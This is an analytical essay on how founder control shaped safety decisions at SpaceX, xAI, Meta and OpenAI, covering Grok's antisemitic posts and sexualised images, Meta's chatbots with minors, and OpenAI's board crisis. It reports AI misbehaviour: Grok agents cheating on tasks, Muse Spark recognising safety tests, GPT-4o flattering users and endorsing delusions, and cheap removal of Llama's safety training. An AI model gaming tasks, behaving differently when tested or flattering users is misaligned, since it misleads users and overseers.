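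Outsiders can't easily check how well the FAA's predictions have worked. In October 2026, Vogell and Philip obtained SpaceX's report on the January 2025 explosion, but the FAA had redacted information showing where debris fell. According to the report, SpaceX tracked the debris partly with videos taken by tourists on cruise ships and at a Club Med resort.

### NASA as a customer

A launch licence doesn't protect the people on board, because Congress has barred the FAA from regulating their safety until 2028, apart from some narrow exceptions. For astronauts flying to the International Space Station in SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, NASA oversees safety through its contract with the company. The agency sets design requirements, reviews test results and decides whether its astronauts will fly.

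In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand in Florida as SpaceX prepared to fire its escape engines. SpaceX had flown the same capsule, without a crew, to the International Space Station a month earlier. SpaceX and NASA traced the explosion to a leaking valve, which had let propellant into the wrong pipes, and SpaceX replaced that type of valve with a seal that stays closed until the engines are needed. SpaceX then had to demonstrate the escape system in flight. Crew Dragon carried two astronauts in May 2020, 406 days after the explosion, and NASA certified the spacecraft for regular missions that November.

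NASA can ask for much more than the FAA because it cares whether the mission succeeds, while the FAA looks only at danger to bystanders. SpaceX accepted this scrutiny because NASA was paying for the spacecraft. Musk controlled SpaceX as firmly as he did during the Starship tests, so the difference in pace has more to do with the passengers and the customer than with his control.

A customer's power also depends on having another supplier. After Boeing's Starliner capsule returned from the International Space Station without its crew in 2024, SpaceX's Crew Dragon was the only American spacecraft NASA could use to send astronauts there. During a quarrel with Trump in June 2025, Musk wrote that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Crew Dragon. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA could not have replaced the service quickly.

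### Grok's antisemitic posts

No American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release. Grok replies publicly to users on X, so a change to its instructions can within minutes affect what millions of people see.

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of established news media and asked X's users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on. On 4 July he said that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

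xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated extremist views from other users' posts. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been too eager to please.

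The account is plausible but incomplete. Two days before the posts, xAI had also added a line to its published instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed that line on the day of the incident. Musk had publicly asked for a less politically correct chatbot, though there is no public evidence that he ordered either set of instructions.

In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change and promised that staff would no longer be able to alter Grok's instructions without review. Either the review missed the July change or it did not cover that part of the software.

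A clearer case of Musk's direct influence came on 10 July, as The New York Times reported that September. Grok had told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and wrote that he would "fix in the morning". The next day's version named low birth rates instead, a long-standing concern of his. Musk changed a released product overnight because he disagreed with its answer, whereas he needed the FAA's approval to use a new control room for a Falcon 9.

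### Sexualised images

In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users began asking it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

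Authorities responded within days, though mostly by starting inquiries:

| Date in January 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation from X. |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok. |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation. X says it will stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. |
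| 16 | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop producing illegal images. |
| 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. |

X announced its main restriction before Ofcom had reached a finding and before the Commission had opened its case. X probably acted because of the public outcry and the threat of losing access to whole countries, since British ministers had said they would support blocking it. The restriction worked badly at first. Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January and found that it still made sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they told it the subject had not consented.

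Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X. His warning put the responsibility on users, as Tesla did with drivers who misused Autopilot. Users chose to make the images, but X built the tool and could limit it for everyone at once.

### Safety staff and the safety framework

CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around the same time. The Washington Post reported the next month that the team had two or three members for most of 2025. Both accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, and neither shows that the three left because of the image generator. But a team of that size would struggle to test a product with image, video and text features, even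 if it could veto a release.

xAI did have a safety framework, a published document setting out which risks a developer tests for and what it requires before release. It issued a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and published one in August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4. For the risk of losing control of a model, the framework's main test was a set of questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. Grok 4 scored 43%.

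A limit of one lie in two is very lenient, and xAI published it only after releasing the model. The framework also focused on catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so following it perfectly would not have prevented the antisemitic posts or the sexualised images.

Later models still do badly on some tests of honesty. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which include measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Founder control alone does not explain this gap well, because two models from Google, whose founders control its parent company's votes, differed just as widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini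 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

### How long outside bodies took to change a release

| Event | Outside body | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew Dragon explosion, April 2019 | NASA | First flight with astronauts | 406 days |
| SN8 launch, December 2020 | FAA | Next flight | 55 days |
| First full Starship, April 2023 | FAA | Next flight | 212 days |
| Flight 7 break-up, January 2025 | FAA | Next flight | 49 days |
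| Flight 8 break-up, March 2025 | FAA | Next flight | 82 days |
| Flight 12 booster failure, May 2026 | FAA | End of the FAA's review | 52 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | None with power of approval | xAI withdraws the instructions | 16 hours |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Ofcom and others | X announces its main restriction | About 3 weeks |

On these figures the chatbot changed fastest, but the figures measure different things. Starship was not flying over anyone while it waited for the FAA, whereas Grok was making the images during the three weeks before X's main restriction. A delay in prior approval costs the company money, but a delay in regulating a product after release lets it continue harming people.

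Formal decisions about online services can take far longer than three weeks. The European Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023, over matters including its blue verification badges, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. If X had ignored the outcry over Grok's images, European users might also have waited two years for a binding decision.

The FAA caused only some of the waiting between rocket launches. SpaceX also had to build another vehicle and find out what had gone wrong, which it would have done without a regulator. A failed launch destroys an expensive rocket in public, so Musk has strong reasons to fix the fault. A bad answer from Grok costs almost nothing to produce, and engineers can change the software in minutes. American regulators also have a weaker legal case for restricting a chatbot, because the constitution protects much of what people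 publish but does not protect launches that could drop debris on an airliner.

These differences make it impossible to say how many of Grok's failures a licence would have prevented. The image tool is the easiest case to judge. Users found the fault by asking Grok to undress people, so an examiner could have found it before the release by testing the tool on a few photographs for an afternoon.

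## Meta: a majority voter and chatbots used by minors

Safety staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, objected to romantic and sexual chatbots around the time the company released them in early 2024. Their messages, which later became court evidence, partly show how the company overruled them. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded the company in 2004, is its chairman and chief executive and holds most of its shareholder votes.

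### Zuckerberg's votes and the other shareholders

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 60.8% on 1 April 2026. Almost all of it comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He holds about 13.5% of the company's stock and could sell almost a third of his stake without losing his majority, assuming the shares he sold became ordinary ones.

Losing the majority would not immediately give the other shareholders control of the board. Shareholders now elect every director each year. Once the Class B shares carry less than half the votes, directors will move to staggered three-year terms, and only the board will be able to fill vacancies.

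As a controlled company, Meta is not required to have a mostly independent board, but it has chosen to have one. In 2026, the board classified 11 of its 12 nominees as independent. Zuckerberg's votes are still enough to elect or reject any of them.

Shareholders have repeatedly asked the board to give every share one vote. In 2025 the proposal received 25.8% of the vote, with 1.29 billion votes for and 3.70 billion against (The Bitcoin Pulse, 2025). NorthStar Asset Management, which made the proposal, claims that 88% of outside shareholders supported it. Based on the vote counts, the figure would be about 82% if Zuckerberg had roughly as many votes then as in 2026.

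*Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, calculates the results of Meta's 2026 annual meeting with and without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming that he backed every director and opposed every shareholder proposal.

| 2026 vote | Support overall | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publishing results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Zuckerberg's re-election as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
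| Proposal on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Proposal on child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Outside shareholders want equal votes, but they would also have re-elected Zuckerberg and defeated both proposals closest to the chatbot dispute. Some may have cared about child safety but disliked these proposals. Even so, the results give little reason to think that equal votes alone would have made Meta more cautious.

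### The rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but permitted some comments on a child's attractiveness. One example involved an eight-year-old, although Meta's minimum age is 13.

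The document was more than 200 pages long and recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

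The approvals were supposed to catch any bad examples that got into such a long document by mistake, but Meta removed the passages only after a journalist asked about them. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what replaced the passages.

### What the court documents show about Zuckerberg

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In January 2026 the court released internal messages that the state had obtained for the case. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages and notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The evidence about his role therefore comes from other people and varies in strength.

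| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety managers opposed letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. | Written exchange in January 2024 between Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, global head of safety |
| Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens", and to stop adults using under-age chatbots for romance. | An employee's message in February 2024 relaying his views |
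| Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. | Summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls. | Messages between two employees in March 2024 |
| Zuckerberg drove Meta's rejection of its safety staff's recommendations. | The attorney general's allegation, which Meta disputes |

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not fully answer the state. A chatbot can have a romantic conversation with a 15-year-old without being explicit, and according to the March messages, staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. Zuckerberg could have banned explicit conversations with younger users and still overruled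 staff who wanted a stricter limit.

The evidence on parental controls is less direct. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". If the account is accurate, Zuckerberg overrode the staff, though the group's leaders may have exaggerated or misunderstood what he had said. An employee without direct access to Zuckerberg would have found that hard to check, so managers at a founder-controlled company can sometimes end an argument by citing the founder.

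Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. The concern had therefore reached senior management, but Clegg did not have the power to veto the approach.

### Changes and the New Mexico judgment

After the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced parental controls, which Zuckerberg had rejected the year before, according to the employees' messages. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's warning, it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready.

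The New Mexico trial began the next month. The jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks its platforms posed to users under 18. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The verdict was not specifically about chatbots.

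In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the second phase without a jury, ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to nearly $942 million, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. The total equals about four days of Meta's 2025 operating income.

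Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults may not use the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. He rejected Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people had misused the chatbots, because the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got around its other safeguards.

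He was more cautious about the rest of Meta's business, refusing to order changes to its recommendation algorithms, infinite scrolling or automatic video playback. This was partly because the Constitution protects speech and Section 230, a federal law, limits websites' liability for what their users post. He did not apply either protection to the chatbots. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, had told Reuters that a company that produces troubling material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it, though she thought the legal questions remained open.

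The order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the safeguards, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Most of Meta's obligations last five years, and an appeal pauses that period if the company posts a bond. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure. Meta must instead report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach.

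Federal action has been weaker. After the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and Senator Edward Markey again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots (Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored AI companions. These steps can expose a company's decisions and lead to enforcement, but they cannot by themselves force it to change its product.

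### Llama and the release of model weights

Meta could remove teenagers' access to its companion chatbots because it ran them on its own computers. It gave up that power over many of its Llama language models by releasing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model independently, and Meta cannot recall their copy or force them to install a safety update.

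In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. That July, Meta let the public download Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses and prohibited harmful ones.

A licence gives Meta grounds to sue someone who misuses a model, but does not stop the model from working. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. *BadLlama* (2023) describes removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

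Zuckerberg set out the case for openness in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that:

1. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find its faults.
2. Open release stops a few companies from controlling the technology.
3. Large institutions with more computing power can use the same models to defend against people who misuse them.
4. Meta benefits because it does not depend on a competitor's AI system.

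The first two points are real advantages. The third depends on the kind of danger. Defenders may be able to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, but they cannot produce and distribute a vaccine as quickly. The fourth is a commercial reason and would apply even if openness made the world less safe.

Because an open release cannot be reversed, it also justifies more testing beforehand than a hosted release with the same probability of a fault. If a serious fault becomes apparent a month after release, a company that hosts the model can restrict it, limiting most of the harm to that month. With open weights, the harm can continue for as long as people keep using their copies.

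Zuckerberg has since become more cautious about openness. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, through its own app and website without publishing the weights. It offered selected partners preview access for use in their own software and said it hoped to release later versions openly. Meta runs its Muse agent as an online service, so it can change or suspend the agent centrally.

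Safety may not have been the only reason for the change. Meta was spending heavily on AI, and publishing its best models would have let competitors use them. Zuckerberg had the same voting control when the company published Llama and when it kept Muse Spark closed. Meta's directors say they oversaw the AI strategy, including the development of its most advanced models, but shareholders had no vote on either release decision.

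### Who can stop a model

Meta published its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. It covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Staff and outside experts would work out how someone might cause a catastrophe, test whether a model helped, and place it in one of three categories:

| Risk category | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
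| Critical | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts. |
| High | The model would help significantly but not enough to carry out the plan. | Do not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. |
| Moderate | The model would not help significantly. | Release it with suitable safeguards. |

Senior managers would review the evidence and could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. They ultimately reported to Zuckerberg, so their refusal to approve a release could not bind him.

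The word "uniquely" also narrowed the highest category. If a rival had already released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model would no longer be unique. This is reasonable if people who want to cause harm can already get equally good help. But if several companies apply the same test, each release can make the next one easier to justify, even when the new model is cheaper to use or harder to monitor.

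Before Meta released Muse Spark, the outside safety group Apollo Research tested a near-final version and found that it recognised safety tests more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found some evidence that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in a few tests unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but decided that the problem did not justify blocking the release. Meta's judgment may have been correct, but Apollo Research could not have delayed the launch if it had disagreed.

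Like xAI's framework, Meta's 2025 framework was about catastrophes, so it did not cover chatbots' romantic conversations with teenagers. Meta's content rules allowed those conversations.

### The privacy settlement

Meta's shareholders had a chance to test the directors' oversight duty in a derivative suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their proper consent. The scandal became public in 2018, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty.

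The shareholders alleged that Zuckerberg and other directors had knowingly let Facebook violate an earlier privacy agreement with the FTC. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a larger penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to proceed, and a trial began in July 2025. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

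The settlement was for $190 million, and its terms became public that November. NorthStar calls it the second-largest on record for a derivative suit over directors' oversight, which is consistent with the larger settlement of $237.5 million by Boeing's directors. The amount is less than 4% of the FTC penalty and, as usual in a derivative suit, goes to the company.

Zuckerberg could outvote the other shareholders at a meeting, but he could not use his majority to keep their lawsuit from going to trial. The case settled before the court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty. The privacy suit was pending throughout 2024, while Meta was deciding how its chatbots could talk to teenagers, and the threat of liability did not prevent a safety failure with the chatbots.

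The FTC affected the board more directly, because its agreement with Meta requires an independent committee to oversee privacy. Since June 2025 that committee has also overseen compliance for generative AI and young people's well-being. Only another independent committee can recommend members for it. This gives the directors responsible for chatbot safety some protection from Zuckerberg, although he can still vote them off the board.

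Meta may yet have to pay far more over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October 2026, a judge in a separate New Mexico case over the scandal ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Jurors had found that Meta committed more than 43 million violations by making misleading statements about how it handled personal data, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). If Meta has to pay the full amount, Zuckerberg will bear about $3.4 billion of the cost through his stake, and shareholders who could not outvote him will bear most of the other $21.6 billion.

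## OpenAI: a board that fired a founder and could not make it last

Sam Altman had none of the voting power that protects Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Altman co-founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled that company. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could not elect or remove directors, and Altman had no direct stake. Any four of the six directors could therefore dismiss him as chief executive. Four did so in November 2023, and the board agreed to take him back four days later.

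### The dismissal and return

| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Microsoft hears the news only shortly before the public. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who has just lost his post as the board's chairman, resigns. |
| Saturday 18 | Investors press for Altman's return. The chief operating officer tells staff that the board did not act over misconduct or the company's safety practices. |
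| Sunday 19 | Talks about a return fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Around midnight Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI research group there. |
| Monday 20 | More than 500 employees sign a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The number passes 700, out of about 770. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, signs too. |
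| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces late in the evening that Altman will return under a new board. |

More than 90% of the staff had signed the letter. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Employees had also been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The signatures don't show how much of the revolt came from loyalty to Altman, concern about the share sale, or anger at directors who would not explain themselves.

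Microsoft's offer probably did the most to weaken the board. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, not to its shareholders. According to the letter, they had told managers that letting the company collapse could be "consistent with the mission". That position might have been credible if the collapse would have ended the work. But Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and if the directors had held out, Altman could have led much the same team there, where the non-profit had no authority.

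Unlike the superstars Hamdani and Kastiel describe, Altman drew his power less from investors than from employees who were willing to leave and a business partner that could afford to hire them all.

Altman's victory was incomplete, since he and Brockman lost their board seats and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation.

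### Why the directors acted

The directors gave almost no reasons at the time, but Toner offered some on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter.

The most specific allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed releases. The journalist Keach Hagey describes three incidents in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman:

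- In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to the GPT-4 model. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.
- Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting in which Altman and Brockman had not mentioned it.
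- In 2023, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told her he had not said so.

Sutskever had also written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He later testified that much of his evidence had come from Murati.

Former directors criticised Altman's honesty again in May 2026, when they testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder (Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026)). The jury also heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra). Campbell said that the model in a release involving the Deployment Safety Board posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (TechCrunch's *Elon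 Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's claim was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. OpenAI relies on a review that the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024 after examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the review's main finding, that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him.

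The review and the directors' accounts conflict less than they seem. A director can think every model released so far is safe and still conclude that the board can't oversee the next release, because the chief executive's statements about approvals are unreliable. If Hagey's account is right, the mistrust was partly about release decisions, even though no particular model caused the dismissal. The boards of OceanGate and Uber had a similar problem.

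The directors also made mistakes. They had prepared a legal case for removing Altman but not a case they could put to employees, and they had not secured Microsoft's support. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

### How a model gets approved

OpenAI's safety framework for catastrophic risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The process for a major release works as follows:

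1. Staff test the model's dangerous capabilities and write a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical one would create a danger without precedent.
3. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical one also needs them during development.
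4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

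OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make the exception narrower than the one in Meta's 2025 framework.

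The current version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and Stokel-Walker still described its decision process as current in November 2026. OpenAI has since published a second document to comply with Californian and European rules, though OpenAI (2026) calls the framework "the foundation" of its approach. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document, which leaves out several of the framework's commitments. These include commitments to stop developing a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist and to have the Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

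### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of its equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and they used that leverage to obtain commitments on safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee much clearer powers than the Preparedness Framework does:

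- The committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company.
- It can order safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets the framework's standards.
- A contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security questions, the committee and the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
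- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

On paper this is a real internal veto, because Altman, as chief executive, cannot override it. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee would have a "pretty active role". But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders can't tell how much the veto covers.

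The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

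Delaying a release is much less confrontational than dismissing a chief executive. Employees keep their leader and their shares, so they have little reason to threaten to leave. That may be why the committee met no resistance even though the 2023 board met so much. But if a chief executive defied the committee, the foundation would have to go to court or replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him, and the staff might again take his side.

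The committee's independence has limits too. Until September 2026 every foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its part-time members may therefore depend on the company for the test results they are supposed to question.

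Both attorneys general had anticipated the problem of shared directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback and once led OpenAI's alignment research. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can assess technical evidence independently, but two directors cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

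### GPT-4o: a short test and a flattering update

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had been under pressure to finish its tests for catastrophic risks in about a week, to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days. By comparison, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*.

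The comparison with GPT-4 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because GPT-4o was a smaller advance in capability and OpenAI already had experience with similar models. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model low risk in three of the four areas it then tested and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Its rules at the time allowed it to release models rated medium or lower.

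A correct rating doesn't show that a week was long enough. If the tests had revealed a serious danger on the last day, staff would have had to ask the company's leaders to cancel a public event. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee about two weeks after the launch, with Altman as one of its four leaders, and made it independent of him that September.

The second failure involved an update to the same model, GPT-4o. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. After the update, the model flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas and endorsed delusions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

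OpenAI published an explanation a few days later. Engineers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

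The testers could not stop the update, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to their doubts. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical. This could strengthen future objections, but OpenAI didn't say that a tester alone could block a launch.

The Preparedness Framework would probably not have caught the problem, because it is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from it ten days before the update, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for models' behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Meta's and xAI's frameworks had the same gap.

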